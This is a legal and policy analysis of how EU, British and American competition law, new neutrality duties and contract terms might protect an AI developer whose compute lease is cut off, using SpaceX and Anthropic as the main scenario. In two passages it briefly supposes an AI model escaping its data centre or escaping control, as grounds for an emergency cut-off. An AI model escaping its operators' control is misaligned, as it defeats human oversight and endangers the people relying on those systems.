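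The judgment, like a neutrality duty, gives companies a reason to keep new infrastructure closed, because an owner that uses a whole data centre for its own AI would still be protected by *Bronner*.

### Whether *Android Auto* applies to compute

A public cloud fits the Court's description well. Amazon and Microsoft built their clouds largely to rent computing power to other companies, and that computing power makes an AI developer's product more attractive by letting it answer faster or run a better model. If either company were dominant, it would struggle to argue that its cloud was a private facility like Mediaprint's delivery network.

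Other infrastructure is harder to classify. SpaceX's AI unit used Colossus 1 for its own models before leasing it to Anthropic. The Court asked what a platform was developed for, which suggests the original purpose matters, but a company that has rented out a whole data centre can hardly claim the data centre is closed. Google's TPUs raise the same problem, because Google designed them for its own work and only later rented them out.

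It is also unclear how open a platform has to be, and to whom. *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (III)* (Ibanez Colomo, 2025) gives the example of an operating system that is open to app developers but not to makers of other devices. If a device maker asks for access, either test could apply. A cloud company could similarly argue that it is open to ordinary businesses but has never offered clusters of 100,000 connected chips to the public.

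The biggest difference between Android Auto and compute is that many apps can use the same template, but developers have to compete for a limited number of chips. Suppose a dominant cloud company has 100,000 chips. Customers have rented 60,000 of them, its own AI team uses 30,000, and 10,000 are idle. The company would have trouble justifying a refusal to rent the idle chips to a rival. If the rival wanted 25,000, the company would have to take 15,000 from its own team or from other customers, and *Android Auto* does not settle whether it must.

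*Commercial Solvents* favours the rival if the company would have to take the chips from its own team, because refusing would reserve an input for the company's own product. But Zoja, the customer in that case, needed only a small part of its supplier's output, whereas a frontier developer may need most of a site's capacity.

An older case about oil is more useful for deciding which customers a supplier may put first in a shortage. During the oil crisis that began in 1973, BP cut its deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buying group, by much more than those to other customers. The Commission considered this an abuse, but the Court disagreed in 1978. BP had ended its regular contract with ABG about a year before the crisis, so ABG was only an occasional customer and BP could put its regular ones first. By that reasoning, a developer that first asks for chips during a shortage has a weak claim compared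 with an existing tenant. The rule also leaves a gap, because a supplier could end a rival's contract while chips are plentiful and then treat the rival as an occasional customer when chips run short.

### Objective justification

Even a dominant company may refuse if it has a good enough reason. In *Android Auto*, the Court accepted that Google could refuse if it had no template for charging apps and making one was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise Google had to develop one within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate price that covered the actual cost and left it some benefit.

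Reading the duty to develop a template as a duty for a cloud company to build more data centres for a rival would stretch the judgment a long way, since a template is a piece of software and a data centre can cost billions of dollars. A court could more easily require the company to offer the rival a fair share of the next chips to arrive, at the normal price. Google also argued that it needed to allocate its development staff rationally. The Court did not list this among the sufficient reasons for refusing, but it allowed for the problem by giving Google time to do the work and payment for it.

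A supplier that claimed to be protecting the public from dangerous AI would face a difficult precedent. Hilti made nail guns and tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails in them, arguing that those nails were unsafe. In 1991 the EU's lower court replied that a dominant company shouldn't take it upon itself to remove products it considers dangerous. The United Kingdom, where Hilti did this, had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had not asked those authorities to act.

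Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. If SpaceX were dominant and cut off Anthropic because it thought Claude was dangerous, it would have to explain why it hadn't gone to the Commission. SpaceX would have a much better defence if a model was escaping from its data centre, since it would be protecting its own systems and wouldn't have time to wait for an official decision.

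### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the rules for WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to connect their systems to the messaging service. The new policy banned general-purpose AI assistants. Once it took effect, people could no longer talk to ChatGPT and similar chatbots through WhatsApp, but they could still use Meta's own assistant.

The AGCM acted first, ordering Meta in December to suspend the ban in Italy while it investigated. The Commission opened an investigation that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. It sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026, and on 4 March Meta readmitted the other assistants for a fee. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* reports that the Commission issued further objections on 15 April, finding that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban,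 and extended its case to Italy.

On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it describes the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". This wording closely follows the reasoning in *Android Auto*. The order was only the second of its kind under the EU's current procedural rules, after one against the chip maker Broadcom.

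To issue an interim order, the Commission needed to find only that Meta appeared "at first sight" to have broken the law and that serious and irreparable harm could follow without urgent action. It hasn't finished its investigation. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order will last until the case ends or June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for.

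Meta's complaint about price is reasonable. Access used to be free, but that doesn't prove only free access is fair, and *Android Auto* allows a company to charge. However, the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said competitors couldn't sustain Meta's fee. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that other assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

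In 2023, American judges rejected a similar claim over Facebook's rules for app developers. A dominant supplier of compute in Europe will therefore probably face closer scrutiny than in America if it closes a service that it used to offer to rivals. Raising the rent steeply instead might not protect it, if a rival couldn't pay and stay in business.

The WhatsApp case is only partly comparable to a cut-off of compute. WhatsApp gives an AI company access to users, not to the chips that run its model. Other companies' chatbots put some load on Meta's systems, but Meta could readmit them without removing anyone else. The order also came nearly eight months after Meta announced the ban. Anthropic could lose SpaceX's chips 90 days after receiving notice, so an order that took eight months would come too late to prevent the interruption.

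### The Digital Markets Act and the cloud

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) was meant to avoid such delays. The Commission designates certain large companies as "gatekeepers", which must then follow a fixed list of rules, even if no one has proved that they abused a dominant position.

On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their clouds, AWS and Azure, the first cloud services to be designated. The companies have six months to comply. The Commission had opened two investigations on 18 November 2025 and issued preliminary findings on 25 June 2026. Neither cloud met the DMA's numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a report that cloud companies had avoided designation because they mostly sell to large organisations,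 whose individual users are hard to count.

The Commission therefore had to rely on other evidence that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were important. It found in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* that the companies were the EU's two largest cloud providers, had led the market for nearly twenty years, and used proprietary technology that made it hard for customers to leave. It added that their investments in AI strengthened this position. In its earlier findings, summarised in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the Commission had gone further and called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in how customers choose a cloud.

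*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft's criticism has some merit for AI, because Google competes more directly with Anthropic than Amazon or Microsoft does.

The DMA has no general duty to supply cloud services. These are the rules most relevant to a cut-off:

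| Article | What a gatekeeper must do | How it could help an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5(8) | Not make customers sign up for another of its main platform services | Prevents some bundling |
| 6(2) | Not use customers' private data to compete with them | Limits what the supplier's AI team can do with information about a rival |
| 6(6) | Not restrict users from switching between software and services they reach through its platform | Makes it easier to use another company's software on the same cloud |
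| 6(9) and 6(10) | Let users take out their data, and give business users access to data they generate | Makes moving to another cloud easier |
| 6(12) | Offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks | None, because it doesn't cover the cloud |
| 6(13) | Not impose disproportionate conditions for ending the service | Mainly helps a customer that wants to leave |

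Article 6(12) of the DMA comes closest to a neutrality duty, but its list of services appears to omit cloud computing deliberately. Kirkwood notes that few DMA rules were written with cloud computing in mind. Even the rules on switching and data in Articles 6(6) and 6(9) refer to "end users". A developer that uses AWS to serve its own customers would normally count as a business user, so it would have to rely on Article 6(10) for its data.

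The Commission could still propose extending the duty in Article 6(12) to the cloud. The DMA allows it to extend a rule from one kind of platform to another without a completely new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. When the Commission opened the two investigations into Amazon and Microsoft, it also began examining whether the DMA's rules suit the cloud, and that work continues. An extended rule would apply to a gatekeeper's general terms of access, so it might do little for a developer that had negotiated a private contract for a large cluster.

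The DMA also protects only customers in the EU. If Amazon reduced the compute it supplies to Anthropic in the United States, the DMA probably wouldn't apply, even though Europeans use Claude. It would cover a French developer such as Mistral if that developer rented from AWS. SpaceX isn't a gatekeeper for cloud services and has no duties under these rules.

### Switching rules in the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies of all sizes to let customers move to a competitor or to their own computers. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice, and it normally has to complete the move within 30 days after that, or within seven months if there are technical obstacles. From January 2027, providers can't charge for the move, including for transferring data out (GeekRadar, *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers*, 2026),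 but a customer with a fixed-term contract may still owe a penalty for leaving early.

The Data Act's switching rules make it cheaper for a developer to leave a supplier that gives poor service, and the threat of leaving may improve the service. But the Act doesn't oblige the old supplier to keep serving anyone or the new one to have spare chips. A developer would also still have to rewrite software that engineers had adapted to TPUs or Trainium.

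A lease of a whole cluster may fall outside the Data Act. The Act defines cloud services much as Ramzanali's bill does, and that definition hardly describes Colossus 1. The Act also has exceptions for services that a provider built mostly for a single customer.

### The British inquiries

The Chapter II prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 is the British version of Article 102. British courts still generally have to follow EU competition judgments from before 2021, including *Bronner*, but since Brexit they don't have to follow new ones. They could therefore adopt or reject the reasoning in *Android Auto*. If they rejected it, a developer might have to prove in Britain, but not in Germany, that its compute was indispensable.

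But British courts can act quickly. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, fearing that criminals could use them to launder money. One of the companies, Dahabshiil, which many Somalis in Britain used to send money home, sued for abuse of dominance. The High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until the trial, though Dahabshiil had not yet proved its case and the court didn't have to decide whether the bank's fears were justified. The two later settled. A developer facing a cut-off on safety grounds would probably seek the same kind of order, but a court would be more reluctant to grant one if keeping the service running could cause serious harm.

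The CMA finished an investigation of the British cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had about 30% to 40% of customers' spending and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Fees for moving data and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching. The CMA also found that Microsoft harmed competition by charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on Amazon's or Google's cloud. It recommended considering both Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status" but didn't impose remedies itself.

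This status is the British counterpart of being a gatekeeper. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can give it to a large company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA then writes requirements for that company instead of applying a fixed list of rules. These can include trading on fair and reasonable terms, not discriminating between users, not favouring its own products, and giving users reasonable notice of important changes. Such a requirement could come much closer to a neutrality duty for compute than anything now in the DMA.

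The CMA's current inquiry is unlikely to lead to one soon. It opened an investigation in 2026 into whether Microsoft should have strategic market status, but is looking mainly at business software such as Windows and Office. If it designates Microsoft, it could stop the company from making that software more expensive on other clouds. The CMA would probably need a separate designation for Azure to set rules on who gets scarce chips.

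### If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease

EU competition law can apply to an eviction from a data centre in Tennessee. In 2017 the Court of Justice confirmed that EU law covers foreign conduct if its foreseeable effects in the EU are immediate and substantial. Many European businesses use Claude, so Anthropic could argue that losing a large part of its compute would affect them.

Anthropic would probably still lose, because SpaceX doesn't seem to be dominant in the market for rented AI compute. Europe's lower threshold for dominance would help Anthropic only if the Commission defined a narrower market, such as very large clusters that a developer can rent at short notice. SpaceX could have 40% or 50% of that market in a shortage, but there are no public figures to show it.

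Anthropic might also argue that it was locked in. In *Hugin* (1979), the Court accepted that a company that sold only about an eighth of all cash registers was dominant in spare parts for its own machines, because companies that repaired them couldn't use anyone else's parts. Anthropic can run the same software on other companies' Nvidia chips, so its case would be weaker unless it could show that nobody else had enough chips to spare.

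If Anthropic could prove that SpaceX was dominant, the European result might differ sharply from the American one. Article 102 doesn't require proof that SpaceX gave up profit, as Gorsuch's test does. If SpaceX took back the chips to train Grok, a European authority could compare this with *Commercial Solvents*, where the supplier also wanted to keep an input for its own product.

Much would then depend on how the authority classified the data centre. Under *Bronner*, Anthropic would have to show that it couldn't carry on without SpaceX, but it has several other suppliers. Under *Android Auto*, it might only have to show that the eviction could hinder competition between AI models, and a delay of several months to a leading developer could be enough. SpaceX would reply that it built the site for itself and only rented it out temporarily, as both companies knew when they agreed on 90 days'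 notice. That is a good argument, and it is stronger when the contract clearly describes the lease as temporary.

SpaceX's use of the chips afterwards would also matter. If it leased them to Google on similar terms, it wouldn't be reserving them for its own models, although Google's Gemini would still benefit. If it needed only half of the site for Grok but evicted Anthropic from all of it, the Commission could argue that a partial cut-off would have been enough.

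Some member states also protect companies that depend on a supplier that isn't dominant. German law prohibits a company from unfairly obstructing a customer that has much less bargaining power and no adequate way to switch suppliers, and France has a comparable rule on economic dependence. EU law lets member states apply stricter rules than its own to a company acting alone. Anthropic is probably too large and has too many suppliers to benefit, and a German court might doubt that it should hear a dispute over a lease between two American companies. A small German developer that trained all its models on one cloud would have a much better claim, and it could ask a local court for an injunction without waiting for the Commission.

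## Whether access rules can be made to work

Existing competition law would probably not help Anthropic if SpaceX gave it 90 days' notice, so protection would have to come from new rules or from Anthropic's own contracts. Jackson and Hogg are cautious about new rules. They doubt that access duties from industries such as telecoms suit a technology that changes this fast, and they expect that a "fair" price would be hard to define when suppliers spend so much on research. They would want stronger evidence, before any new regulation, that suppliers are likely to shut rivals out and that competition law would come too late. But other industries have tried most of the proposed remedies, which gives some idea of how each would work for compute.

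### Measuring worse service

A neutrality duty that banned only cut-offs would be easy to evade, because a supplier could keep a rival as a customer but serve it badly. In a 2026 essay, Besanson and Marcelo Celani propose a duty for companies selling access to AI models that addresses this problem. It would cover a supplier only if many products depended on its model, the model stayed clearly better than its substitutes, and the supplier sold applications that competed with its customers' products. Nobody would have to prove that the model was an essential facility.

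The supplier would have to serve rivals' applications to the same standard as its own, allowing for real differences in cost and risk, and publish regular statistics on its service quality. It would also have to offer similar customers similar terms and settle disputes quickly. When a model selects another company's software or services to complete a task, the supplier would have to record which services were available to the model, which one it selected, and whether a commercial deal influenced the selection.

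An auditor could check the quality of service in four steps:

1. Select requests of the same kind, from the same region, at the same service level and under similar traffic, some from the supplier's own application and some from its customers.
2. Measure how long the answers take, how many requests fail, and how many the supplier turns away because of usage limits.
3. Look for a lasting gap, for example one of more than 15% over seven days.
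4. Ask the supplier for documented, objective reasons for the gap.

Besanson and Celani measure the slowest answers as well as typical ones, using the time within which a supplier answers 95% or 99% of requests. Suppose a supplier answers 95% of its own coding assistant's requests within 2 seconds and 95% of a rival's within 2.4 seconds. The gap is 20%, so the auditor would investigate. The supplier might then show that 0.2 seconds of the difference comes from distance, because its own assistant runs in the same building as the model. The auditor would compare 2.4 seconds with 2.2 and accept the remaining gap of 9%.

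A supplier that knew the threshold could stay just below it. If it slowed a rival by 30% on three days a week and the auditor averaged the daily gaps, the average gap would be about 13%. It could also recognise the auditor's test requests and answer them faster, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Records of ordinary customers' requests are harder to manipulate, but the auditor would have to collect them from many companies. Jackson and Hogg think insiders will often be the best source of evidence in such technical markets, so protecting whistleblowers might reveal more than additional tests.

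These audits suit model access better than data centre leases, because a popular model answers millions of similar requests a day, while SpaceX has only a few large tenants, each with a different contract. For leases, a regulator could require the supplier to keep a register of every order, refusal, promised date, delivery date and repair time, including those for its own AI team. With such a register, an investigator could compare how Google treated Meta and other customers in 2026 without relying on unnamed sources.

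### Dividing scarce chips

In a shortage, a neutrality duty also needs a rule for dividing the supply, and the draft bill by Ramzanali and Rajan doesn't contain one.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips to allocate for the coming year. Its own AI team and a rival developer each want 50,000, and other tenants want 40,000. Last year the company's team used 40,000 chips, the rival 16,000 and the other tenants 24,000.

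| Rule | Owner's AI team | Rival | Other tenants | How the owner can influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past use | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | It runs unimportant work on spare chips before the shortage, to increase its past use |
| To the highest bidders | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | Its AI team bids up the price |
| In order of arrival | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | It tells its own team about new chips first, and the rival last |

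Allocating capacity by past use fills the whole order from the owner's team but only 40% of the rival's, because the rival is growing faster. A regulator could limit manipulation by measuring use over a period that ended before anyone expected a shortage, but that wouldn't help a rival that was still small then.

The auction in the table assumes that a chip is worth $30,000 a year to the rival, $24,000 to the other tenants and $20,000 to the owner's team, and that everyone pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids what a chip is worth to them, the price is $20,000. If the owner's team bids just under $24,000 instead, everyone gets the same number of chips as before, but the rival pays almost $200 million more. The owner's team pays more too, but that money stays within the company. A regulator could bar the owner's bids from setting the price, though it would then need another way to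 decide how many chips the owner's team may keep.

A queue for capacity favors customers who learn first that new capacity is available. An outside administrator could announce it to everyone at once and record the orders, but large customers would still have an advantage if they could commit billions of dollars within a day.

Allocation by past use best protects a tenant that has just received notice, provided the notice doesn't affect its allocation. Allocation by price protects a tenant that can outbid the others. A queue offers very little protection, because the tenant would have to rejoin at the back.

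Whichever rule applies, the owner or a large tenant might take chips only to keep them from others. Busy airports have a similar problem with take-off and landing slots. An airline normally keeps a slot for the next season if it uses it at least 80% of the time, and some airlines have flown nearly empty planes to meet that target. AI companies could run pointless training jobs to meet a similar target for chips.

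American sales law already has a loose rationing rule. When an unforeseen event leaves a seller of goods unable to fill all its orders, the seller must divide what it has among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way, but it may set some aside for its own manufacturing. The rule covers chips but not ordinary cloud services, and a chip maker could argue that this allowance lets it keep some chips for its own AI team.

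### Enforcing neutrality within 90 days

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce their bill. They suggest Congress could choose the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator, and could also let state attorneys general and private companies sue. States might pass neutrality laws, as California did for internet providers in 2018. Besanson and Celani want regular audits, temporary orders when an audit finds discrimination, and penalties that depend on the supplier's revenue from running models.

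Regular audits would be too slow for a tenant with 90 days left. The European Commission took nearly eight months to order Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp, and that was an emergency measure. A faster rule could require a large supplier to notify the regulator before cutting off a rival, and to keep supplying the rival until the regulator had made a first decision. Similarly, under American merger law, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days while the authorities review it. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as an AI model escaping control.

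Under a neutrality duty, SpaceX would have to show that it would also have ended the lease of a similar tenant that didn't compete with it. If it wanted the chips for Grok, it would have to explain why its own team should get all of them. The regulator could judge these claims much more easily if it already had a register of orders and a rationing rule. Without them, it would probably spend most of the 90 days collecting information.

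Suppliers would also adapt. SpaceX could offer rivals only three-month leases, so that it never had to give notice. A regulator could treat a refusal to renew as a cut-off, but the duty would then turn every short lease into a long one.

### Nvidia's promises to China

China's competition regulator imposed supply duties on Nvidia in April 2020, when it approved the company's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment that connects chips in data centres. According to Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), the regulator put Nvidia's share of the world market for GPU accelerators at 90% to 95%. It worried that Nvidia could force customers to buy chips and networking equipment together. The European Commission had approved the purchase without conditions because it expected little effect on competing chip makers.

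Nvidia promised to supply Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, not to tie the two products together, and to keep them compatible with competitors' equipment. It also had to let customers stockpile up to a year's supply. Akin Gump thought this was partly a precaution against tighter American export controls. The conditions were to last at least six years, and the regulator kept two of them secret.

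Duties like these are common in China. The law firm Clifford Chance (2022) found that they usually preserve existing contracts and ban discrimination in price, delivery time and after-sales service. A developer can check whether its supplier has kept such promises if it knows what other customers receive. The right to stockpile can be checked without that information and would give a company that buys chips much more time than 90 days' notice, but a company that rents computing time can't stockpile it.

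The regulator began investigating Nvidia in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that the company had not fully kept its promises. PBS reported that the announcement was one sentence long and mentioned no punishment. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* notes that the regulator did not say which conditions Nvidia had broken. According to Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*, Nvidia has said in filings that the finding concerns its compliance with American export controls, which force it to sell less powerful chips in China. If that is the whole complaint, Nvidia could not have satisfied the Chinese regulator without breaking American law.

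Politics probably affected the case too. Fortune (2025) reported that the finding was widely seen as a signal to Washington. Two months later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. An unnamed American official cited by SupplyChainBrain said that these included the Nvidia investigation. But Stan reported on 3 December 2026 that the regulator still hadn't published its final conclusions. Nvidia has been able to ask the regulator to lift the conditions since April, but they remain binding until it formally does so.

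The dispute is poor evidence of how well a supply duty works in ordinary conditions, but it does show that a supplier can face opposite demands from two governments. Ramzanali and Rajan's bill would excuse a provider that was complying with American law, but a foreign regulator might not accept that excuse. The regulator in this case took more than four years to open an investigation and has not finished it two years later. There is no public sign that any customer has received more chips as a result.

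### Illumina's offer to Grail's competitors

In 2020 Illumina, the leading maker of DNA-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Other companies working on such tests depended on Illumina's machines, so the FTC feared that Illumina would hold them back to help Grail. In 2021 Illumina tried to reassure its customers with an "open offer", a contract that promised American cancer-testing companies the same prices and access as Grail for 12 years. An outside auditor would check that Illumina kept its promises, and customers could take disputes to binding arbitration.

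The FTC rejected the offer in 2023 and ordered Illumina to give up Grail. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a majority of the commissioners objected that the offer would have to "foresee and foreclose all possible ways" in which Illumina could harm Grail's competitors. A compute supplier can also disadvantage a tenant in many ways that are hard to list in advance. For example, it might assign its best engineers to other customers or design its next data centre around its own model.

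In December 2023 a federal appeals court found enough evidence that Illumina's purchase of Grail would harm competition, but ruled that the FTC had judged the offer too strictly. Illumina only had to show that, with the offer in place, the purchase was no longer likely to reduce competition substantially, not that the offer removed every risk. The court sent the case back to the FTC, but Illumina decided within days to give up Grail and separated from it in June 2024, so nobody learned whether the offer would have worked.

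An offer like Illumina's would help a developer much more than a general right to equal treatment. It would guarantee supply for years, and the developer could go to an arbitrator without proving an antitrust violation. But Illumina made its offer because it wanted to complete a purchase. SpaceX doesn't need anyone's approval to keep leasing out its data centres, so regulators have no opportunity to demand such a promise.

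### Telephone sharing after 1996

The 1996 law behind the *Trinko* case applied to every large local telephone company, whether or not it wanted to buy anything. Competitors could lease individual parts of a network or a complete line, including the switching equipment. The FCC based the price on what an efficient modern network would cost, which was often less than the telephone companies had spent on their own networks.

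The telephone companies fought the rules in court for eight years. The Supreme Court rejected the FCC's list of shared parts in 1999 but upheld its pricing method in 2002. An appeals court then rejected revised versions of the list in 2002 and 2004. In December 2004 the FCC decided to stop requiring companies to lease complete lines and gave competitors about a year to move their existing customers. By then competitors served nearly a fifth of American telephone lines, many of them leased this way. AT&T and MCI, which had leased millions of lines, agreed in early 2005 to sell themselves to two of the local companies.

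Sharing brought in competitors, but their businesses depended on a rule that the FCC could withdraw. An AI developer that relied on a neutrality duty without arranging other suppliers would take the same risk.

Some of the enforcement worked well. A local phone company couldn't offer long-distance service to its own customers until regulators agreed that it had opened its network, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. New York's regulator also measured how Verizon handled competitors' orders and could make it pay for poor results. Regulators settled the complaints behind *Trinko* by March 2000, long before the courts decided the case. Governments could offer AI suppliers a similar reward, such as faster grid connections for data centres that serve rivals on equal terms.

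Telephone regulators, however, didn't have to ration lines. When a household switched companies, its line went to the new company, so the customer decided who got the line. A regulator deciding whether a cluster should go to Anthropic or Grok would have no such customer choice to follow.

### Separate ownership and internal firewalls

If SpaceX didn't own Grok, it would have no reason to evict Anthropic to help Grok, but it could still threaten eviction to get a higher rent.

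Breaking up an existing company can take years. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, the two sides settled in 1982, and AT&T gave up its local telephone networks in 1984. Congress could order a faster break-up by law, but the companies would still have to divide their staff, debts, software and contracts. A newly independent data centre company might also sign a long contract that reserved most of its chips for its former owner, so the law would have to limit such contracts.

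Stopping a merger is quicker than enforcing access rules. Jackson and Hogg describe Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, for $40 billion. American, British and European authorities feared that Nvidia would restrict access to those designs, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, less than 18 months after announcing it. Nobody has had to supervise Nvidia's treatment of Arm's customers since. But merger control can't separate businesses that a company built itself, such as Google's cloud and its Gemini models.

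An internal firewall restricts what the staff of two businesses with the same owner can tell each other. China required Nvidia to keep its GPU and networking teams apart and to store other manufacturers' confidential information separately. A similar rule could keep Anthropic's orders secret from Grok's engineers, but it wouldn't prevent Musk from cutting off Anthropic's supply, because he controls both businesses.

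Britain tried a stronger kind of firewall with BT, its former telephone monopoly. In 2006 BT put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to treat BT's competitors and BT's own retail business alike. Ofcom, the communications regulator, later decided that BT still had too much influence over Openreach, and in 2017 BT agreed to make it a legally separate company within the group. The same year, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused its contracts in 2013 and 2014 to reduce the compensation it owed other companies for installing business lines late. A start-up that received its chips late might not survive a three-year wait for compensation, as large telecoms companies could.

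### Protection by contract

A developer doesn't have to wait for a regulator if its contract already protects it. These are some of the terms it could ask for:

| Term | How it helps after notice | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Gives the developer more time to find other chips | The supplier may refuse, or charge more |
| Gradual wind-down | Reduces capacity in steps | The supplier can't hand the whole site to a new tenant at once |
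| Right to match | Lets the developer stay if it pays as much as the next tenant would | It doesn't help if the supplier wants the chips for its own models |
| Payment for early termination | Helps pay for replacement compute | Money is of little use if nobody has spare chips |
| Emergency arbitration | Can produce an order to continue supply within weeks | The arbitrator can only enforce what the contract promises |

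A gradual wind-down can make a supply cut-off much less disruptive. By rough estimates, Anthropic has 5 gigawatts of capacity, including 1.7 from SpaceX, and gains another 0.375 a month from other suppliers. If SpaceX ended all its supply after a 90-day notice period, Anthropic's capacity would first grow to 6.1 gigawatts, then fall to 4.4, and take four and a half months to return to 6.1. If SpaceX instead withdrew its chips evenly over the six months after the notice period, Anthropic would lose about 0.28 gigawatts a month, which is less than it would gain from other suppliers, so its total capacity would never fall.

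Suppose a sudden move would cost Anthropic $10 billion and there is a 5% chance each year that SpaceX will force one. Anthropic should then be willing to pay about $500 million a year, or roughly 1.3% of its full rent, for terms that remove that risk. SpaceX might want much more, because the right to take back its chips could be worth billions of dollars if rents doubled. Anthropic could get such terms more easily when compute is plentiful, before it needs the protection.

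Enforcement can be fast if the companies plan for it. The International Chamber of Commerce, whose arbitration rules many international contracts use, normally expects an emergency arbitrator to decide within 15 days of receiving the file. A contract could also require the supplier to keep the chips running until that decision. A supplier might still ignore the order, so the termination payment should be high enough to make that unprofitable. Even a good contract may fail if the supplier goes bankrupt, since American law often lets a bankrupt company abandon its contracts.

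Using several suppliers protects a developer without enforcement, but only if the suppliers are unlikely to fail together. Four cloud providers offer less protection if they are all waiting for the same delayed Nvidia chips. A developer also needs to plan which work to stop first if it loses capacity. Pausing research that can wait a few months frees chips for more urgent work and costs less than keeping spare chips idle.

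If a developer owned its chips and leased space for them from an ordinary landlord, the competitor could not switch them off. But the developer would have to raise the money in advance and would bear the loss if demand fell. Preparing a site also takes far too long to help a developer that has already received notice of a cut-off.

### Publicly owned compute

A government could also own compute and rent or lend it to developers. Jackson and Hogg suggest that competition authorities might support public compute to help smaller companies overcome the cost of building their own. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models. The European Commission expects each to have about 100,000 chips, less than half as many as Colossus 1.

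Centres of that size could train a start-up's model or support independent research, but no planned gigafactory could replace the compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities need enough compute to test companies' claims about their AI without depending on those companies. He doesn't propose unlimited public compute for everyone.

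A public centre could help a smaller developer within 90 days if it kept some chips free or could interrupt its research projects. Keeping expensive chips idle for emergencies would be hard to defend to taxpayers, so interrupting research is more realistic. Officials would still have to decide which developers to help, and they might favour national or politically connected companies. Publishing the criteria and having an independent panel apply them would reduce that risk, but the panel would have to meet within days, whereas research computing centres often award computing time only a few times a year. Public centres that run on Nvidia's chips would also offer little long-term protection if Nvidia itself refused to supply.
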